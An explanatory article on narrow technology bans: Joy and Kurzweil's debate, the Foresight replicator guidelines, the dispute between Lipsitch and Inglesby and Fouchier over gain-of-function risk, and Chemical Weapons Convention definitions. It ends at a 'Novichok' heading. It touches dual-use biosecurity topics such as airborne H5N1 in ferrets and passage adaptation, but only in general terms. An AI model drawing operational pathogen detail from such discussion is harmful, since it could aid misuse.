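# Banning one dangerous area of research instead of a whole technology: how narrow bans are defined and enforced, and whether they work

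## What does it mean to give up only part of a technology?

Partial relinquishment means deliberately giving up one dangerous part of a field of research while continuing the rest. A country practises it when it bans cloning babies but allows cloning cattle. Biologists would practise it if they agreed never to build mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in all known life, but kept studying mirror-image molecules. The broader term *relinquishment* covers any decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because the technology seems too dangerous. Scientists and governments have tried or proposed narrow bans in genetics, weapons research, artificial intelligence and virology, where a small part of gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property) could make a virus more dangerous.

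The vocabulary dates from 2000, when the American technologists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil disagreed in print about how much technology people should give up.

### Joy's essay

Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his warning in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) named three technologies that he feared: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetic engineering could give an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory the power to make a new plague. Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, could lead to the "assembler", a hypothetical machine that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Escaped assemblers might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere, a scenario that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Joy also expected computers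 to reach human-level power by about 2030, and he thought that intelligent robots able to copy themselves might then displace humanity.

The three technologies are connected by self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a single replicator can become many. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy gave Walker the example of influenza, which takes over part of the body to make more of itself, so the harm can grow far beyond the first act. Bombs, by contrast, must each be made in a factory. Joy also worried about who could do the work. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. The newer technologies would mainly need knowledge, which people can copy freely. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

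Joy dismissed defences because he thought that no shield would be ready in time and that a protective swarm of nanomachines could itself attack the biosphere. He proposed relinquishment instead, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that verification would be hard, and harder the more the forbidden activity resembled legitimate work.

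It is less clear which kinds of knowledge Joy meant. He approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers took care. His main concern about genetic engineering, which he called "narrower" than the general debate, was that it gives people the power to create a plague. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, but he did not specify which parts of the three fields he meant, and he remarked that the fields do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. He later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. The sociologist James Hughes, who favoured international regulation, found that Joy's call had little effect on policy but lent support to a growing movement against nanotechnology and biotechnology (Hughes (2007), *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*).

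### Kurzweil's levels

Kurzweil, an inventor, had caused much of the alarm. Joy dated his unease to a conversation with him in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), accepting that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was right. He wrote that the disagreement was about "granularity", and set out three levels.

At the broadest level, people would give up all modern technology, as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted. At the next level, they would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil took this to be Joy's position, though Joy's essay can be read less strictly. At the narrowest level, which Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, researchers would give up particular things within a field without abandoning it.

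Kurzweil thought a ban on all of nanotechnology was unworkable because nanotechnology is not a single project. Many industries are making their products smaller, for many reasons, and all of them would end up at nanotechnology. He also thought a ban would push the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. The philosopher Max More and the law professor Glenn Reynolds opposed broad relinquishment too. To show how closely benefits and risks are linked, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. But if that claim were true without exception, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible as well. Kurzweil's case therefore depends on finding some dangerous part that can be separated from the rest, and he offered two candidates, both from nanotechnology.

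### Two bans on replicators

One candidate was a ban on physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. The other was a ban on replicators that contain their own code for replication. The first rule depends on what a device can do outside the laboratory, while the second depends on where its instructions are kept, which an inspector could in principle check from the design. A device that held its own code but could run only on an artificial fuel would be allowed under the first rule but banned under the second.

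The second rule depends on a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Living things carry a complete set of their own plans, and so did the earlier designs for self-copying machines. Merkle moved the plans out of the machine. As Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe it, the arrangement works like this:

1. The designer separates the computer from the constructor, which is the part that assembles molecules.
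2. The computer is an ordinary large one under human control. It stores the plan, does the calculation once and reduces the plan to very simple commands, such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".
3. The computer broadcasts these commands to a great many constructors at once, for example as pressure waves through the liquid around them.
4. Each constructor carries out the commands as they arrive and keeps no copy of the plan. The commands may produce a product or another constructor.
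5. If the broadcast stops, the constructors have no plan to continue from, and the copying stops too.

Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot function alone. In Kurzweil's version, the codes come from a secure central server.

The protection is limited because the permitted machine is very similar to the forbidden one, and a builder with bad intentions could put the memory back. Freitas and Merkle report that Merkle's first specification, published in 1992, still put a computer on board the assembler, and that he removed it later that year. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, conceded that each level of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication.

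Biology is a harder case. Kurzweil considered the broadcast architecture impossible there, at least until engineers could replace DNA with codes supplied from outside. Something like a broadcast does happen inside a cell, where the nucleus sends out chemical instructions and thousands or millions of ribosomes use them to build proteins. But the cell carries its own DNA, so no outside operator can switch the signal off. Rules about engineered viruses or bacteria therefore need a different dividing line.

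### The Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil took the first of his two bans from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute's guidelines began with a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, before the quarrel.

The June 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines contained one flat prohibition, that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other provisions were softer. Developers should discourage evolution in self-replicating systems, make replicators leave audit trails, and build in safeguards such as termination dates, reliance on broadcasts, or dependence on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. If a device held enough information to describe how to make it, the designer should encrypt that information so that any copying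 error would scramble it. Kurzweil's second ban was therefore stricter than the guidelines, which allowed a device to carry its own plans.

Compliance was voluntary. The drafters suggested cheaper insurance for developers who certified that they complied, and they wanted to limit access to the more advanced technology to those willing to follow the rules. They did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it.

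The first company to back the principles was Zyvex, which employed Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the people who had worked on the text. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but would be easy to relax later. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible standards for safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

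Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, gave a more precise definition of an autonomous replicator as a device that has both the machinery to build another device like itself and the instructions, with the means of interpreting them, to direct the building. A machine that lacks either falls outside the definition. He added that molecular manufacturing doesn't need autonomous replicators, since specialised tools fixed in place, as in a factory, could do the job. Both the guidelines and the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* compare a machine removed from such a factory to an unscrewed light bulb, because it would be inert.

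If that is right, this ban gives up almost nothing, because the field can reach its goals without the forbidden part. Kurzweil doubted this, according to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, in which a Foresight colleague recalled a dinner with him around the publication of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil suspected that the move away from replicators was largely political, and he thought people would still need them to defend against hostile ones. Nobody has built a machine of the kind in dispute, so the guidelines have never had to restrain anyone.

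### Did Joy accept the narrow version?

Joy took part in a Foresight workshop on the guidelines in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. He also commented on a later draft. But in 2003 he told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written. In the same interview he rejected government control and said that scientific communities had to police themselves.

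The clearest evidence is an article that Joy and Kurzweil wrote for the *New York Times* of 17 October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*, they called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats. The proposed limits were fine-grained, covering the publication of one kind of result and leaving influenza research alone.

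Joy had therefore come to support narrow measures, though that did not mean he thought they were enough. Kurzweil's position had changed too. In a February 2004 statement, he credited the control of computer viruses to the wide availability of knowledge about them and warned that restricting that knowledge would have made matters worse, but twenty months later he was asking for limits on a genome.

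### Bans, pauses, money and licences

After deciding which part of a technology to give up, people still have to choose what kind of rule to use. A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, and researchers can impose one on themselves. A funding prohibition stops a government from paying for the work but leaves privately funded work legal. A licensing rule lets people do the work only if they get permission and meet the license's conditions.

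Whether a laboratory may clone human embryos for research depends on the kind of restriction its country has chosen. German law makes it a crime. The US Congress bars federal money for it, but a privately funded laboratory may proceed where state law allows. In Britain a laboratory can apply for a licence. The best-known moratorium in genetics dates from 1974, when a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference could discuss the risks. A moratorium can also be very broad. Hughes notes that the campaign group ETC wanted one on all nanotechnological research.

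Researchers sometimes follow a condition on funding even when it doesn't legally bind them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA that private laboratories were free to ignore, yet the Foresight Institute observed that private researchers kept submitting their plans for review. The institute was citing the NIH rules as a precedent for its own, so it had a reason to stress their success.

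All these rules have trouble with dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. Hughes gives the example of Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. A ban on deliberately making deadlier viruses would not have covered their work, and a ban broad enough to cover it might also have prohibited a good deal of ordinary pest control research.

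A wide or vague rule also tends to cause a chilling effect, in which researchers abandon lawful work because they fear it might be judged forbidden. A virologist might drop a permitted vaccine experiment, for instance, because she cannot tell how a reviewer will classify it. Displacement is a different failure, in which the forbidden work continues in another country, with another funder, by another method or in a secret programme. Kurzweil predicted displacement when he warned about driving technology underground.

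### Judging a ban

The success of a narrow ban depends on whether the forbidden work stops, whether the danger falls, what neighbouring work the ban also prevents, and how long it holds.

A ban can exist without stopping the work. Joy's "shining example" was the American renunciation of biological weapons, and the United States did dismantle its arsenal. But Hughes points out that after 1972 the Soviet Union and several other parties to the convention secretly expanded their own programmes, so whether the work stopped depends on the country. Work can also be absent because nobody yet knows how to do it, in which case the ban is not the reason. This is true of the replicators covered by the Foresight rule.

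The danger may persist after the work ends if nature or an unbanned method can produce the same hazard. Continued work does not always increase the danger, since defences can improve in the meantime. A ban's effect on neighbouring research therefore matters partly for safety. Hughes warns that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hold back the vaccines and detectors meant to protect people from them. A count of lost research has to include projects that scientists abandoned out of caution, which leave little trace.

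Whether a rule lasted long enough depends on its purpose. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines step by step, but the Foresight Institute still judged that they had achieved their intended effect. A moratorium may end early simply because the risk turned out to be smaller than people feared. But a ban on something permanently dangerous has to survive changes of government and remain effective as the forbidden work becomes cheaper and easier to do.

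## What are the arguments for and against banning a sub-field?

The argument for a narrow ban has four premises:

1. The research could cause extreme and irreversible harm.
2. Its benefits are small, or safer work could provide them.
3. People can separate the dangerous work from the research around it.
4. Forbidding the work would reduce the danger.

If all four premises hold, people should give up the dangerous work and keep the rest. Advocates often leave the last one unstated, although much of the opposition targets it.

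*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies a test from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of ethics for clinical research, to experiments that create new viruses capable of causing a pandemic. An experiment that endangers human life must have benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. According to the 2016 ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledged that the code concerns experiments on human subjects but thought its reasoning applied to risky research in general.

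Critics reject different premises of the case for a ban. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, disputes the size of the risk. Other virologists doubt that safer experiments would teach them as much. The biologist David Baltimore thought it impossible to devise controls that would cut off one area of fundamental research. Max More and Glenn Reynolds, who responded to Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, denied that giving up technology would make people safer.

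### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the pause with what they called an illustrative calculation. It concerned avian influenza that researchers had altered to spread between mammals. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic by the number of people the pandemic would kill:

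1. **Infection.** American laboratories working with "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest level of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so the chance was about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
2. **Escape.** A simulation put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 10 to 20 per cent. Simpler models ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby used the wider range.
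3. **Pandemic.** Multiplying the two gives a chance of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.
4. **Deaths.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. The new strain might kill between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected. The higher figure is close to the recorded death rate among people who caught H5N1 avian influenza.
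5. **Expected deaths.** The product is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's published calculation appears to contain an error. It puts the death toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The low end of their final estimate is consistent with 17 million, since 0.01 per cent of 2 million would be only 200.

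An expected death toll is an average over many possible outcomes. In almost every year nobody would die, and in a very few years a great many people would.

A second set of records, from the BSL3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave a higher estimate. Those laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, one person working full-time for a year would be expected to cause between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths.

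Lipsitch and Inglesby listed several reasons their estimate of the risk might be too high. For example, many of these experiments take place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary BSL3, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. But the count of 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the infection rate look lower than it was, and countries with weaker standards might have more accidents.

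### Fouchier's recalculation

Fouchier's team had made an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. In January 2015 he published his own estimate of the risk at his laboratory at Erasmus MC, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used historical averages and ignored the laboratory's precautions. His estimate started from the American records, in which none of the infections involved a virus, and then reduced the risk for each precaution.

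| Step | Fouchier's adjustment | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches a virus, per person-year | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, experienced staff working in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination, 65% effective | Multiply by 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drug after exposure, 80% effective | Multiply by 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
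| An infected worker starts wider spread | Lipsitch and Inglesby's range | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | Divide by 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic strains | Divide by 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the chance of infection by the chance of spread gives a risk of at most 3 × 10⁻¹² per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected an infection to spread to others less than once every 33 billion years, a risk he called "negligible".

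At the upper ends of their ranges, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. They differ by a factor of 2,000 on the chance that a worker is infected, and by a factor of 20,000 on the chance that the infection spreads. Fouchier also thought the assumed infection and death rates were unrealistic, but he offered no alternative numbers. If his probabilities are right, the death rate hardly matters, because even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add only about 0.05 expected deaths per year of work in his laboratory.

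### The inputs in dispute

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied in the same journal with *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), which pointed out that zero recorded infections does not mean zero risk. With no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, not far below the original 0.2 per cent. They also argued that Fouchier's figure per person was too low because it counted everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they worked there.

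They called the tenfold reduction for better containment arbitrary but agreed that some reduction was fair. They thought Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the original records already had that protection. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious; Fouchier had assumed a hundred times. Quarantine would help only if somebody noticed the infection before it spread.

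Accidents can also happen after dangerous material leaves the laboratory that takes the precautions. In three incidents in 2014, staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved such material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff in the laboratory that sent the material could not have protected people in the laboratory that received it.

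Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger case, because Fouchier's largest reductions in estimated risk were assumptions rather than measurements. But his laboratory's containment was clearly better than average. A middle estimate, dividing the original infection rate by ten for containment and the chance of spread by eight for vaccines and drugs, with no allowance for quarantine, is between roughly 20 and 24,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

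Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited work by Toby Ord and colleagues on the chance that a risk model is wrong. When the predicted risk is very small, that chance can easily exceed it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model fails and that, if it does, the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01 per cent. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate.

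On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, each laboratory-year would have to save at least 2,000 more lives than the same money spent elsewhere to be justified. They judged the balance "evidently unfavorable" for experiments that make avian influenza more transmissible. They supported a pause until the risks had been properly assessed, but not a permanent end to everything the pause covered. In January 2015, Lipsitch went further and called for an end to research on potential pandemic pathogens, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*.

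If Fouchier's figures are right, the risk of accidents does not justify a ban. He concluded that the work should restart in any laboratory with precautions comparable to his own, which amounts to a licensing rule. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, also asked for something close to licensing, with open review and senior officials approving each experiment.

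Neither calculation includes deliberate misuse. Someone could steal the virus or rebuild it from a published paper. Good containment doesn't prevent rebuilding, so a low accident rate would not by itself show that the research is safe.

### Could safer research provide the same benefits?

Defenders of the ferret experiments say the work helps health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature. If a mutation allowed H5N1 to spread between ferrets, officials could look for it in birds and prepare vaccines sooner. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in viruses there.

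Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had shown that these warnings improved decisions. The E627K mutation was thought to make influenza more harmful and more transmissible. It caused concern when it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, but it had neither effect in that virus. The virus had already spread around the world without it, so officials who relied on the mutation as a warning sign could have missed the pandemic.

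The risk and the benefit of the experiments both depend on whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would also spread between people. Fouchier argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, the estimated pandemic risk would fall to a quarter, which by their figures is still very high. But three out of four warnings based on the experiments would then be wrong. Fouchier maintained that ferrets could still reveal basic facts about airborne transmission, much as mice do in immunology.

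A ban may block knowledge that safer research can't provide. Before the ferret experiments, virologists could not prove that a small number of mutations would let H5N1 spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the experiments had settled this, but they saw no sign that the result had changed preparations for an H5N1 pandemic, for which some countries were already stockpiling vaccines.

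### What is a delay worth?

A ban that stops the work for ten years may still only delay it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. A ban on one sub-field lets the rest of science continue, so if Bostrom is right, it can only postpone the capability. But the conjecture is about capabilities, not methods, so a dangerous method might disappear for good if a safer one can do the same job.

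In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that technology will reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes in advance and at global governance.

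If a dangerous capability will arrive anyway, the value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a ban closes ten laboratories for ten years. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the ban avoids between 200,000 and 140 million expected deaths in that decade. Using Fouchier's highest probability and the worst death toll, it avoids about five expected deaths. But if the laboratories later run the same experiments under the same conditions, the ban only postpones those deaths. The delay saves lives in the long run if vaccines or containment improve in the meantime, or if other research makes the experiments unnecessary.

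Reynolds expected dangerous uses of nanotechnology to have an advantage at first and defences to catch up as the technology matured. According to the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he warned that Joy's limits might slow useful work and so lengthen this "window of vulnerability".

The strength of this objection depends on which technology the ban delays more. People are exposed from the time the dangerous technology arrives until the defence against it does, so a ban shortens the exposure if it delays the danger by more years than the defence. For example, a ten-year exposure would shrink to four years if the ban delayed the danger by eight years and the defence by two.

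A ban on a whole field is likely to delay the defence as much as the danger, and it may barely delay the danger if reckless developers ignore it. A narrow ban has a better chance of delaying the danger more than the defence. The US funding pause of 2014, for example, did not apply to disease surveillance or vaccine development. Reynolds's objection still applies when the forbidden experiments are needed to build the defence, as supporters of the ferret experiments believed those were.

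### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom himself recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, trace the idea to his book *Superintelligence*. They developed it into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). The paper starts from climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of others. Some technologies make another technology safer, and some can replace it at lower risk. Governments could therefore reduce danger by changing which technology comes first, even if both are eventually developed.

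This approach requires predicting what a technology will do and changing how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. Governments could influence the timing through research budgets and regulation, and philanthropists and companies could do so through their choice of projects. Sandbrink and colleagues name synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as promising areas for the approach.

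A government would then pair a narrow ban with money and effort for defences. In virology, it might stop paying for experiments that make influenza more transmissible and spend the money on better vaccines. But dual-use research can be both a defence and a danger. Fouchier would count his experiments as pandemic preparation, while Lipsitch would count them among the dangers.

### More's objections

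In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More argued that global relinquishment was impossible because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these were terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought enforcing relinquishment by coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He associated the suppression of knowledge with book burning and state control of science.

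He also warned against "partial relinquishment", in which only some people would comply. Responsible developers would give up powerful tools and leave them to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He objected on moral grounds too, because billions of people suffered from diseases that the abandoned technologies might cure.

Most of these arguments apply to broad relinquishment. But More accepted that voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment of inherently dangerous methods might be appropriate when safer paths were available, which is close to what Lipsitch and his colleagues wanted. Their proposal would leave most medical research alone. It also wouldn't leave responsible people without defenses, unless defending against a new pandemic virus requires making one.

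The best reply to the objection about coercion is that some bans need much less of it than others. A government can refuse to pay for an experiment without watching anybody, and that may be enough while the experiment needs public money and a specialised laboratory. If anyone could do the work cheaply at home, only intrusive surveillance could stop it, so More's objection becomes more serious as dangerous work becomes easier. Bostrom accepted the need for such surveillance in an extreme case. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stressed that Bostrom thought mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. Bostrom also held that the case for surveillance and global governance is only as strong as the probability that his hypothesis is true.

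### Objections to using the law

Even people who want certain research to stop may doubt that legislation is the right way to stop it. There are five main objections.

**1. Laws are imprecise.** After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, which defined it in at least 14 different ways. Bills in five states used a definition that suited plant cuttings better than people. It didn't cover the method used to produce Dolly, but it appeared to make identical twins illegal. In 2004, voters in Mendocino County, California, passed a measure on genetically modified organisms that incorrectly described DNA as a protein.

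These examples are embarrassing, but they mainly show that legislators need expert help. A statute can state the purpose of a ban and leave the technical definition to an agency that can revise it. The 2014 funding pause shows that this approach can keep a ban narrow, but that its exact boundaries are hard to settle. Officials identified 18 affected projects, compared with more than 250 active projects on the relevant viruses, and then negotiated with researchers over which of the 18 the pause should cover.

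**2. Researchers can move abroad.** Some prominent stem cell scientists moved to places with more permissive rules. An international ban could prevent this, but countries disagree about what to prohibit. Every country on record at the United Nations favoured a ban on cloning babies, but the attempt to agree on one faltered because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research.

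That failure is partly an argument for narrower bans, since the agreement broke down over the additional prohibition. A national ban can also be useful when it removes a major source of money or expertise. But it does little to stop another country that wants the research, and it applies only within its own borders, whereas a scientist who breaks a professional norm also has a damaged reputation abroad.

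**3. Nobody can predict what research will discover.** In 1889, two German scientists studying digestion experimented on the pancreas, and their work led to the discovery of insulin. Research on bacterial enzymes in the 1960s gave biologists the tools to cut DNA at chosen points. A ban might prevent a similarly unexpected discovery, including one that would have protected people from the danger that prompted the ban.

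Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that money and time spent on one experiment are not available for another. The other experiment might also lead to an unexpected discovery, so unforeseen benefits are a reason to do science in general but not to choose dangerous experiments over safer ones. This argument is strong when a funder moves money to a different project. It is less convincing when a criminal ban stops private research that nobody replaces, or when the banned experiment is the only way to answer a question.

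**4. Laws can stay in force after the science behind them changes.** In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators believed such substances were rare, but scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them. Congress did not change the law until 1996.

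An expiry date is the obvious remedy because it forces legislators to look at the evidence again, but a moratorium can also drag on. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 commentary, reports that a US advisory board approved a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, and that the government then produced no policy for almost five years. No experiments were on hold during that time, but a similar delay under the later funding pause would make it more likely that important work went undone or moved elsewhere.

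**5. Politicians may use bans for other purposes.** In the United States, members of Congress held up a widely supported ban on cloning babies to win a more controversial ban on cloning embryos for research. Moral opinion can also change, as it did on heart transplants and in vitro fertilisation, which many people once opposed. The historian Loren Graham warned that governments could slip from a few controls on fundamental science into abusive ones.

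Self-interest can still affect the decision if it is left to scientists, because researchers have careers and grants at stake and companies have profits. Fouchier, who argued that his kind of research should resume, disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the risk assessment. Codes of conduct, limits on publication and pressure from colleagues are more flexible than legislation, but they depend on researchers caring what their colleagues think.

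## How can a rule say where the forbidden research begins?

Whether legislators write a ban or scientists adopt one themselves, they need a definition that separates forbidden experiments from permitted ones. A definition can fail in two ways. *Over-inclusion* means that it catches harmless work, and *under-inclusion* means that it misses dangerous work. There are five main ways to draw the line, and a rule about influenza research could use any of them:

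1. A list of agents or materials: laboratories may not work with certain named strains.
2. A technique: nobody may adapt a virus to mammals by passing it from one animal to the next.
3. An outcome: nobody may make a virus spread more easily, by any method.
4. A purpose: nobody may work on a virus in order to make a weapon.
5. A measurable threshold that stands in for the danger: nobody may grow more than ten litres of virus.

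The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states, deals with all five. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Article II of the treaty, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), starts with a chemical's effects. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This covers an enormous range of substances, including chlorine, which was used as a weapon in the First World War but is also an ingredient in many commercial products. Banning all of them would shut down much of the chemical industry.

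The treaty avoids this by adding a test of purpose, called the *general purpose criterion*. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

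Because a holder can lie about intentions, the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes this requirement as an objective safeguard against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a medical laboratory would struggle to explain a few tonnes of a toxin, though it could plausibly explain a few grams.

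Researchers can apply a purpose test to their own work before they start. Outsiders find this harder because at that stage they have only a stated aim, a plan and a list of supplies. The test can wrongly cover defensive work that officials mistake for weapons work, and it misses dangerous work done with good intentions. Ron Fouchier intended his ferret experiments as pandemic preparation, so a ban on hostile purposes would not have covered them. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same limitation because it also defines its prohibition by purpose. A purpose test is therefore better suited to weapons programmes than to research that could cause a disaster by accident.

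### The treaty's lists

Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a harmful chemical, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, that tell them where to concentrate. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives criteria for each list, and the main ones are these:

| List | Chemicals that may belong on it | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past chemical weapons, close relatives with similar properties, and ingredients for the final step of making them | Little or none |
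| Schedule 2 | Other chemicals that pose a significant risk, and important ingredients for weapons | Some, but not in large commercial quantities |
| Schedule 3 | Past weapons, other risky chemicals and their ingredients | Possibly in large commercial quantities |

The schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. According to the annex, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unscheduled chemical is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it, and a laboratory can lawfully use a scheduled chemical that it needs for medical research.

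Officials can apply a list before any work begins, since they only need to know what the material is. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook helps them by indexing 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states declared between 1997 and 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. But some entries describe whole families of molecules without naming each one. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that a chemist can compare a molecule with such a description, but the officials who do much of the everyday oversight often cannot. Software could do the comparison, but someone would first have to develop tools that non-chemists could use routinely.

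### Novichok

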